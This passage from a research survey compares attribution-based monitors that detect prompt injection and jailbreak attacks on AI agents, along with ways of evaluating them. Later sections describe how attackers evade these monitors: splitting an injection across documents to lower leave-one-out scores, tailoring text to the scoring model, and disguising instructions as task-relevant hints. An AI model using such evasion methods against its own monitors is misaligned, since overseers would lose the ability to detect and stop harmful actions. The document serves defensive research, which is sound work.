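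That loss isn't directly comparable to the very different figure of two points that Wang and colleagues reported for AgentWatcher. They measured it on inputs without an attack, while Ahad and colleagues used inputs from an attack set. In Ahad and colleagues' setup, a flag cancelled the pending call and deleted earlier tool results. An agent that loses its information halfway through a task will often fail to finish it, even if the flag was correct.

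### When the attack fits the task

Some attacks pass because the attacker wants something that would plausibly help the user. He et al. call this task-injection alignment. When they let an attacker revise its text against AttriGuard, every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The planted text could mention that the site had more information, without telling the agent to go there, and an agent researching the subject would often choose to look.

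Suppose the agent visits the site with probability 0.95 when the text orders it to, 0.90 when the text only mentions the address, and 0.001 when the address is absent. Rewriting the order as a description keeps the address and lowers the log-probability by only 0.05, so the call will normally survive AttriGuard's test and the attack will be missed. Removing the whole passage lowers the log-probability by 6.9, and CausalArmor would probably flag it if the operator had listed visiting a page as privileged. But a passage that mentions a harmless address in the same way would score 6.8, so the score wouldn't distinguish the attacker's address from any other useful one.

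In both task-injection alignment and token alignment, the attacker wants something the model would have produced anyway. Under token alignment, the attacker's output and the normal output share only the opening word, so the monitor can find the attack by explaining later words. When the attack fits the task, they can share the entire call. Explaining more of the call then doesn't help, and the ideal foil may be the same call. If the call visits a website, its safety depends on who runs the site and whether the user would trust it, so the monitor needs information from outside the model, such as a list of approved sites or the user's answer to a question.

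## How to test a target when the output is the attacker's

The evidence for these five targets comes from different tests, and a target can do well on one test and badly on another, so the results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues support the hidden-state norm by masking image regions and counting the attacks that still succeed. Researchers who explain the whole response often check whether the high scores fall on text they planted. Much of the work on contrastive targets uses ordinary sentences with known grammatical clues.

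Four tests are the most relevant to a monitor:

- **Rescoring:** remove the highest-scoring parts of the input, keep the original response and measure how far its probability falls.
- **Regeneration:** remove the same parts, let the model write a new response and compare it with the original.
- **Localisation:** check whether the highest scores fall on text known to be injected.
- **Attack success:** mask the highest-scoring parts and count the attacks that still work.

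### Rescoring the original response

Shilpika and colleagues use two common versions of the rescoring test. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the response's score when the top *k* tokens are removed. Sufficiency measures whether those tokens alone are nearly enough to support the score. The two can disagree if an attacker plants the same instruction twice. If either copy is enough to produce the attack, one copy does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing it changes almost nothing.

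Other versions remove the input a few tokens at a time and plot the score as it falls. *Tracing the Evidence* orders the tokens by the size of their attribution, ignoring the sign, and adjusts the deletion curve so that it never rises. This could mislead a monitor, which has to distinguish the parts of the input that supported the attack from those that opposed it. In the three-part model, the user's request makes the attacker's word less probable, so removing the request makes that word more probable, and a curve that can't rise would hide the increase.

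Nguyen proposes a general rule that a test should alter only the parts that were eligible for a score and measure the same number that the attribution explains. This is fair to each attribution, but rescoring then can't show which target is better. In the three-part model, an attribution that explains the first word ranks the injected text last. This ranking scores perfectly when we test it by rescoring the first word, but the monitor still clears the attack.

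### Generating a new response

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) takes the second approach. It hides up to 20% of the input tokens from the model's attention while the model generates, which keeps the other tokens in their original positions. But if the model has already processed the prompt, the remaining tokens may still carry information from the hidden ones.

Nguyen says that generating a fresh response tests something different from rescoring the original. Suppose a jailbreak includes a request to answer in rhyme. Removing that request makes the original wording far less probable, so rescoring gives the request high importance. But the new response may be just as harmful in plain prose. In that case, regeneration gives the request low importance, provided that the comparison measures harm rather than wording. A monitor looking for the cause of the harm needs the regeneration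 result.

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JOPA*, ran both tests on the same masked prompts. When they masked three random tokens in mental health questions, Llama-2's original response kept 95.8% of its probability per token. But the new response scored only 0.62 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences on which identical texts score 1. This is partly because small losses build up. Over 200 tokens, they make the whole original response about 5,000 times less probable.

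The two tests can also rank methods differently. On general instructions, masking the tokens chosen by Captum reduced the original response's probability per token to 60% of its former value, compared with 77% for a method based on last-layer attention. By this measure, Captum looks much better at finding influential tokens, but the new responses were about equally close in meaning to the originals, with similarities of 0.680 and 0.672. JoPA searches for tokens whose removal makes the original response least probable, so its good results on rescoring are expected, and its results on new text are stronger evidence.

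Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, call this problem "circular evaluation". They had Llama-3.1-8B write biographies from lists of facts, then asked which facts led to a particular sentence. For each method, they measured how well the chosen facts preserved that sentence and subtracted how well the remaining facts preserved it:

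| How the facts were chosen | Gap in whether new text supports the sentence | Gap in the original sentence's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words with the sentence | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| LIME, adapted to use only text | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.147 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.180 |

Word matching did best by far on log-probability, probably because a sentence's exact wording depends heavily on the names and dates it shares with the facts. On new text, it did only about as well as Llama's own explanations, which looked worse than useless on log-probability.

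Rezaee and colleagues treat the new-text measure as their gold standard, but it has a weakness in security work. The measure uses a second model to judge whether the new text supports or contradicts the sentence, and it discards "neither" as an option. A biography that leaves out a birthplace might therefore score near 0.5 instead of zero. When a defence works, the attacker's sentence is usually missing from the new response, so a test for monitors should count omission as a full loss.

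### Finding text known to be injected

Security researchers often know where they put the attack, so they can measure precision and recall. Recall is the share of the injected passages that the method finds. Wang and colleagues report that on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, AttnTrace scored 0.95 on both measures and TracLLM scored 0.80.

The most direct way to compare targets is to plant an attack and check whether the attribution for each target finds it, because the right answer doesn't depend on the target. But the planted text doesn't always cause the response. If an injection fails, a faithful attribution should give it a low score, which the test would count as a miss. Researchers should therefore include only attacks that changed the model's behaviour.

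Even in a successful attack, only some of the injected words may matter. *PromptLocate* (2025) tested a method for locating injected text and found that its recall was lower on AgentDojo's Slack tasks than on the other tasks. Removing the text it located in the Slack tasks still significantly reduced attack success, apparently because the words it missed were less important.

*PromptLocate* also shows why it helps to compare a method's results with those from removing exactly the injected text. When the user's task and the attacker's were both sentiment analysis, its measure of attack success was still 0.09 after the method had removed what it found. Removing exactly the injected text left 0.06, probably because the model's ordinary answer sometimes matched the one the attacker wanted. So at most about a third of the remaining success came from imperfect localisation.

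The way researchers divide the text also affects recall. Wang and colleagues count a 100-word passage as malicious if it overlaps an injected instruction at all. If an instruction crosses a boundary between passages, both count as malicious, even if the second contains only the instruction's last few words. A method that does not flag the second passage loses recall, although it may have found everything that affected the model.

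In most doctored images, the manipulation has no known location, since the attacker can change pixels anywhere. Zhang and colleagues tested some attacks confined to a small patch and report their success. They could also check how many of the masked regions overlap the patch. The match wouldn't be perfect, because the image encoder can spread the patch's effect to other regions.

### When masking stops the attack

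Whether the attack succeeds matters most in practice, but it is weak evidence for a target because an attack can fail for many reasons. An image optimised to produce one exact string may stop working after almost any damage, so masking can prevent the attack even if the scores are highest in the wrong place.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem with image classifiers in *Rethinking Robustness*. In one example, adding slight random noise to copies of an image made a classifier mislabel about half of them. They argue that a test of an attribution method should compare inputs that produce similar outputs, because otherwise it may measure the model's fragility rather than the method's.

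Zhang and colleagues partly checked for general disruption when they zeroed short windows of image vectors. Most windows left the attack working, so not all damage breaks it. But their defence masks the 5% of vectors with the highest scores, which can be scattered across the image. Suppose the attack depends on ten vectors and fails if any one is missing. A random 5% mask would include at least one of them about 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. With twenty vectors, the figure is 64%. Random masking could therefore stop many attacks even if zeroing most short windows stops none. Their comparisons don't include a random mask of the same size.

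*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) includes this control in a study of planted documents written so that a search system will retrieve them. Masking ten random tokens left every planted document among the top five results, while masking the attacker's own tokens made retrieval noticeably less reliable. The experiment doesn't measure what a model writes afterwards, but the same comparison would work for a monitor.

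A random mask may still be too weak a control, because high-scoring parts tend to matter to the harmless reply as well. A stricter control would mask parts that matter equally to that reply but are unrelated to the attack. For images, researchers could mask the regions that score highest on the clean version. They could also enlarge a random mask until it lowers performance on ordinary tasks as much as the defence does, which for Zhang and colleagues was 5.5 points on MM-Vet. If attack success fell from 90% to 10% with the chosen mask and to 20% with the control, correct localisation would account for only 10 of the 80 points.

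### When an axiom check disagrees with deletion

Some researchers judge an attribution by its mathematical properties, without removing anything. For Integrated Gradients, the usual check is completeness. Nguyen measured the residual, the part of the change in the target that the scores leave unexplained, as a percentage of the whole change.

On OLMoE, the model used in Nguyen's earlier comparisons, the median residual was 56% with 20 integration steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The main cause was that the sub-networks the model uses can change suddenly as the input moves along the path, which makes the output jump in a way the gradients don't capture. When Nguyen kept the sub-networks fixed, the residual fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. The same code was almost exact on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely.

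The rankings still beat random orderings on 91% of targets when Nguyen deleted the top-ranked tokens and on 78% when he restored them to an otherwise altered input. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with the size of this advantage (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

In the three-part model, a method can pass one of the two checks and fail the other. At the second word, the injected text adds 6 to the log-odds and the user's request subtracts 2, for a total of 4. A method that returned 12 for the injected text and −4 for the request would rank the parts correctly but have a residual of 100%. A method that returned 0 for the injected text and 4 for the request would pass the completeness check with no residual but attribute the attack to the user's request.

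Nguyen's figures show that these rankings beat a random order, but not that they are good enough for a monitor. The test also scored the model's own earlier words, so some of the success may come from deleting those words, which a monitor looking for planted text would hold fixed.

### AgentWatcher's comparison of methods

Wang and colleagues compared several attribution methods inside AgentWatcher, the monitor that uses attribution to choose which passages a second model reads. Every method explained the same action. The last column below averages each method's results over twelve tests, two attacks on each of six sets of long documents.

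| How the monitor chose the text | Attack success on AgentDojo | Average attack success on long documents |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 48.3% |
| No attribution (second model reads everything) | 0–1% | 3.1% |
| Probability of the action given each passage alone | 0–1% | 3.4% |
| Average attention | 0% | 6.2% |
| AT2 | 0–1% | 4.3% |
| AgentWatcher | 0–1% | 1.7% |

AgentDojo can't separate these methods, because the second model stops nearly every attack even without attribution. The methods differ slightly on long documents, where AgentWatcher does best. But the second model does better by reading everything than by using three of the four attribution methods, so most of the protection comes from the second model.

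AgentWatcher and the average-attention method also start from very similar token scores. They differ mainly in that the average-attention method uses passages with fixed boundaries, so the improvement from 6.2% to 1.7% probably comes largely from how the monitor divides the text. This is useful for designing a monitor but not for choosing a target, because the experiment varies the method and keeps the action as the target throughout.

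### What is known about each target

The table below compares the targets under four conditions. "Measured" means an experiment with attacks is relevant to the cell, "derived" means the result follows from a worked example or an argument, and "untested" means the cell has neither kind of support. For tool calls, a changed first token means the attack adds or replaces a call, and changed later tokens mean it alters only the arguments.

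| Target | Attack changes the first token | Attack changes only later tokens | Short harmful part in a long harmless response | Attacker's aim coincides with the user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Measured: 0.91% of attacks survive masking | Measured: 30.91% survive | Derived: misses harm that starts later | Derived: the opening can be the same without the attack |
| Whole response | Measured: precision up to 0.99 for dictated answers | Derived: finds the injected text | Derived: harmless words can hide the attack | Derived: can't tell an attack from useful text |
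| Hidden-state norm | Measured: 0.91% survive | Measured: 24.55% survive | Derived: no dilution, but there may be no trace of the attack | Untested |
| Contrast | Derived: works with a suitable foil | Measured: exactly zero at the first token in one model; derived: works where the responses differ | Derived: shared words cancel, but later ones may not | Derived: the foil may be the same response |
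| Tool call | Measured: at most 0.6% of attacks succeed with CausalArmor | Derived: ordinary arguments can hide a changed one | Derived: ignores the surrounding text, but misses harm without a call | Measured: the adaptive attacks that beat AttriGuard were of this kind |

The derived cells show that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in real models. The measured cells come from different tests, so readers can't directly compare the numbers in a column. CausalArmor's low figure, for example, includes the effect of a second model that cleans the text. Only the first-token and hidden-state results come from the same masking procedure, and neither has a random control.

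### The missing experiment

A fair comparison would use one model, one set of attacks with known locations and one attribution method, and change only the target, so any difference in ranking must come from the target. Leave-one-out would suit this well because a single set of removals can serve all five targets. Researchers would run the model on the full input and on each version with one sentence removed, feeding it its original response by teacher forcing. Each run gives the first token's log-probability, the length of the hidden vector, the log-probability of the whole response and that of any tool call within it. A second run on each version, with the foil as the response, gives the contrast. For an input of 40 sentences, this takes 82 runs per attack.

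The model would need open weights, so that researchers can read its hidden vectors, and it would need to be an agent, so that every attack can involve a tool call. Researchers would plant instructions at random places in otherwise harmless documents, with a separate set for each of the four conditions in the table. For the contrast, they would use both the ideal foil, which is the response to the original document, and a foil that a real monitor could obtain.

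For each target, the researchers would first record how highly the injected sentence ranks. They would then remove the same number of top-ranked sentences for every target, generate a new response and check whether the attack still works. As controls, they would remove random sentences or equally influential harmless ones instead. They would also repeat the process with a harmless sentence in place of each injection to measure how often each target produces a false alarm.

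The test would need nearly 800 independent attacks per target to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between the 30.91% and 24.55% success rates in the table. Testing every target on the same attacks could reduce that number, but reusing one optimised attack on hundreds of prompts would not.

The fourth condition needs one more comparison, similar to the paired tasks that Ahad and colleagues built. Researchers could place the same sentence in a source the user has authorised and in one an attacker controls, ask for the same action, and check whether the two get different scores under any target.

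## Whether a target holds when the attacker knows it

Monitoring with a given target can find ordinary attacks reliably and still fail once the attacker knows which number is being explained. Faithfulness depends only on whether altering the high-scoring parts of the input the model received changes the behaviour in question. Robustness also depends on what else the attacker could have sent. A target is robust if the attacker can't lower the planted text's score without weakening the attack.

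An attacker can distort the attribution so that the planted text still causes the behaviour but gets a low score. Rearranging the attack may also be enough to hide it, even if the attribution remains perfectly faithful. Suppose the attacker in the three-part model divides the injected text between two documents, and each passage adds 3 to the log-odds of the attacker's word. The word's probability is still 0.982, but removing one passage lowers its log-probability by only 0.30, whereas removing the undivided text lowered it by 2.11. The user's request scores 0.45 for the whole response, so a monitor that flags any text scoring higher than the request would flag neither passage.

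### Same prediction, different explanation

Researchers learned to distort attributions well before anyone used them to monitor language models. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made changes to images that were too small for people to notice. The classifier kept its label, but the high attribution scores moved to other parts of the image. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the features that had ranked highest, which is close to what an attacker would want to do to a monitor.

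*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) did the same to text by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. In one example, a news classifier's confidence in its label fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the Integrated Gradients scores for the original and altered texts had a correlation of −0.07. The altered texts also changed the explanations of classifiers and attribution methods that the attack had never queried. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) later produced larger changes with a stronger attack.

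Methods that remove parts of the input have a related weakness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how researchers trained a model to discriminate on real data while its LIME explanations showed no sign of it. Doing this requires control of the model, which an attacker who only plants text doesn't have.

These results apply only partly to monitors. Ivankay and colleagues had to stay close to someone else's text, whereas an attacker can write anything. But the attacker also has to make the model do something harmful, which is harder than keeping a classifier's label unchanged.

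AmI, an early security tool based on attribution, failed for a simpler reason. It used attribution to find the important neurons in a face-recognition network, strengthened them in a copy, and rejected any image on which the two networks gave different answers. In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) ignored the detector and kept making images that misled the original network until one passed. This always worked, and it took a median of 25 attempts.

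*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) replied that AmI depends heavily on its settings and resists this attack with different ones. This is weak reassurance because an attacker could adapt to the new settings. Carlini also urged researchers to find out why an attack failed before crediting the defence, advice that applies to every test below.

### Curvature and attention

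A gradient attribution is easy to distort if the target curves sharply. For example, the function *x*₁ + 100*x*₂² has gradient (1, 0) when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, so the output is attributed entirely to *x*₁. Raising *x*₂ to 0.01 raises the output by only 0.01 but changes the gradient to (1, 2), so *x*₂ now ranks first.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, looked for a way to reduce this curvature with little extra computation. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that training with a larger learning rate tends to produce a network whose output curves less as the input changes. They also measured how much a small change to an image could change the direction of its attribution map, on a scale of 0 to about 2. For one image classifier, the larger learning rate reduced the average from 0.61 to 0.10.

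The choice of target affects curvature too. In a network built from ReLU units, which are linear apart from a kink at zero, a logit's gradient is constant within each region of inputs and jumps at the boundaries. The log-probability also curves within each region because of the softmax. Explanations of the logit can still be attacked, even though the logit has no curvature within a region for an attacker to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues did this by searching on a smoothed version of the network.

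Attention-based scores have a different limit, which depends on how unevenly a layer can spread its attention over the tokens. Attention weights sum to one, and their entropy measures how evenly they are spread. Suppose a layer now splits its attention equally between two tokens. If the split can never go beyond 60–40, an attacker can shift only a tenth of the attention. If it can reach 99–1, the attacker can shift almost half. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a general version of this and find that the larger learning rate makes attention more concentrated, so the training that steadied gradients often failed to steady attention.

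This is a concern for monitors that use attention to choose which passages to inspect. But the experiments used image classifiers trained from scratch on small datasets, so they don't show how easily an attacker could mislead attention scores in a large language model. The theory about curvature concerns small changes, so it suits doctored images better than planted text, which an attacker can rewrite completely.

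### Three tests with adaptive attackers

Zhang and colleagues tested Gradient Token Masking (GTM), which masks the image regions that most affect the hidden-state norm, against jailbreak images made with full knowledge of the defence. One attack penalised high scores on the regions that GTM would mask, to push the harmful influence elsewhere. Another ran GTM at every step and adjusted the image to work despite the masking. Both had 1,000 steps. The table shows attack success rates under two limits on how far each pixel could change:

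| Pixel limit | No defence | GTM, ordinary attack | GTM, scores penalised | GTM, defence run at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.73% | 0.91% | 4.55% | 19.09% |
| 64/256 | 68.18% | 0.00% | 26.36% | 31.82% |

At the larger limit, attackers who didn't know the defence never succeeded, while those who did succeeded at nearly half the undefended rate. The attack that penalised high scores is the most direct evidence about the hidden-state norm as a target. It suggests that attackers can shift influence away from the top-ranked regions and still succeed fairly often, but Zhang and colleagues report only success rates, so it isn't clear how far the scores fell. The other attack succeeded more often without trying to lower any score, so it tests masking more than the target.

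A better attacker would probably do more damage. Any image within the smaller limit is also within the larger one, so a perfect search would do at least as well with the larger limit. Undefended success instead fell from 82.73% to 68.18% under the larger limit, so the search was missing successful images. Zhang and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation of the masking step, but it made no real progress in 10,000 steps, which they attribute to conflicting gradients. That failure is little evidence about whether a successful image exists, and a search that doesn't rely on gradients might find one.

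He et al. tested AttriGuard, a defence that reruns the agent on rewritten content and blocks any call the agent doesn't repeat. The test covered 61 AgentDojo cases, with up to 200 attempts at each. A language model revised the planted text after each attempt, using a description of the defence and its responses to earlier attempts. AttriGuard ran at its strictest rewriting level, one step above its default. The attacker succeeded in 6.56% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.84% with Llama 3.3 70B.

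Other defences did much worse on the same cases. With Gemini, MELON, which also compares two runs of the agent, stopped every static attack but let through 81.97% of the adaptive ones. PromptArmor let through none of the static attacks and 29.51% of the adaptive ones. When He and colleagues raised the budget to 500 attempts, MELON's failure rate rose to 90.16% and AttriGuard's stayed the same. Some of the planted texts contained instructions aimed at AttriGuard's helper models, but these didn't work. He and colleagues think this is because those models receive little context and have narrow instructions.

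AttriGuard's figures represent four successes with Gemini and six with Llama. Four out of 61 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 16%, so the difference between the two models means little. The gap between AttriGuard and MELON, however, is far too large to be chance. Since all the successes involved the website visit that fits the user's task, a sample with more goals of that kind might have given a much higher rate.

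Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor, which cleans tool results that get higher attribution scores than the user's request, on DoomArena's simulated online shop. The attacker, a language model, read the conversation between the customer and the agent, and could plant instructions in the product database or delete information the agent needed. Across 115 tasks, each run with five random seeds, attack success with Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.87% to 3.65%. This shows that CausalArmor can stop attacks tailored to the conversation. It doesn't show that the attribution scores are hard to evade, because Kim and colleagues don't show the attacker optimising against them.

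Both groups tested PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injected instructions, so its results give some idea of how much this matters. On DoomArena, it held attack success to 5.57%. Against the attacker that He and colleagues built, it let through 52.46% of attacks with Gemini and 55.74% with Llama. The agents and tasks also differed, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap. Still, a low rate on DoomArena does not guarantee a low rate against an attacker who keeps revising the attack.

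### Why the rates can't be ranked

It would be a mistake to conclude from these numbers that CausalArmor is the most robust of the three defences:

| Defence | What the attacker could do | What the attacker knew | Response of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTM | Adjust pixels using gradients | The scores and the masking | Masks 5% of every image |
| AttriGuard | Rewrite text over hundreds of attempts | The method and its past decisions | Blocks the call |
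| CausalArmor | Rewrite shop data during a conversation | The conversation | Cleans the text and asks for a new call |

The models, tasks and definitions of success also differ. A jailbreak succeeds against GTM if the model gives a harmful answer, while an attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent takes a particular action.

In other papers, the word "adaptive" covers an even wider range of attacks. In *SIEVE* (2025), which presents another defence for agents, a language model given the scoring policy rewrote each attack once, and attack success rose only from 5.94% to 7.5%. Persistent attackers usually do far better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues beat eight published defences more than half the time, and that Nasr and colleagues reached success rates above 90% against twelve. AttriGuard was tested against an attacker adapted from Nasr and colleagues'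 work, so its result is more impressive than a similar figure from a single rewrite.

None of the three tests isolates the target. Researchers could extend the comparison proposed in the previous section, which changes only the target, by letting an attacker optimise against each target. They could then measure how much attack success the attacker must give up to push the planted text out of the top-ranked parts. If the attacker can do this without giving up any success, the target offers no protection against attackers who know it, even if it finds ordinary attacks well.

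### Can an attacker evade an action target?

Tool calls are arguably harder to evade than other targets, because the attacker needs the call. An attacker who wants money sent can leave the opening word of the reply unchanged, bury the harmful part in a long response or justify the payment with a plausible story, but the agent still has to make the payment. The attack works only if the agent is likely to make the call, so the attacker can't lower a planted passage's leave-one-out score by making the call less likely. With a first-token target, the passage can score zero without weakening the attack.

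But the attacker can still lower the score by making the call probable even without the passage. The divided injection at the start of this section does this, because each passage supports the call when the monitor removes the other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the risk but expect most attacks to have one decisive passage. However, they observed this in attacks that weren't designed to avoid it, so their results don't show what a determined attacker could do.

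A monitor could remove passages in groups, but the number of groups to test rises quickly. Ten tool results contain 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Dividing the attack is also much harder for the attacker than using a single malicious email, because it requires getting text into several sources that the agent reads during the same task.

MELON's failure is further evidence that choosing an action as the target isn't enough. As Kim and colleagues describe it, MELON compares the agent's decision with the one it makes without the user's request. If the same call appears both times, untrusted content is the likely cause. An injection whose effect depends on the request could therefore go undetected. AttriGuard instead keeps the request and weakens the untrusted content. Both defences examine the agent's actions, but the same kind of attacker beat MELON in 82% of cases and AttriGuard in 7%.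 How the monitor changes the input seems to matter at least as much as the target.

### Attacks on the scoring model

CausalArmor gives the attacker another opening because it computes its scores on a smaller model than the agent. The attacker needs text that changes what the agent does but scores low on the smaller model. Kim and colleagues warn that someone who knows which scoring model a company uses could optimise against a copy of it. The defender would see none of the failed attempts. They recommend keeping the model's identity secret or changing the model regularly.

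Different models tend to agree about influence. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.94 between leave-one-out scores from models that differed tenfold in size. This is encouraging for ordinary text, but a high correlation still allows exceptions, and an attacker needs to find only one. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, the smallest models used for scoring missed more attacks than larger ones, even though nobody had designed those attacks to fool them.

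Secrecy may help less than it seems to. The altered texts that Ivankay and colleagues produced also worked on classifiers they weren't designed for, so an attack optimised against one scoring model might fool another. We don't yet know whether this happens with leave-one-out scores on language models, but it would be fairly easy to test with a few open models.

A monitor could score each call with two models from different families and flag a passage if either gives it a high score. The attacker would then have to fool both, but the monitor would need more computation and probably raise more false alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* offers some support for this approach, arguing that the defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to use signals that attackers can't easily control, such as disagreement between models or the origin of a piece of text.

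If the operator can read the agent's probabilities, it can compute the scores on the agent itself. That removes the gap between the two models, but it wouldn't catch the divided injection, whose low scores are correct for the agent too.
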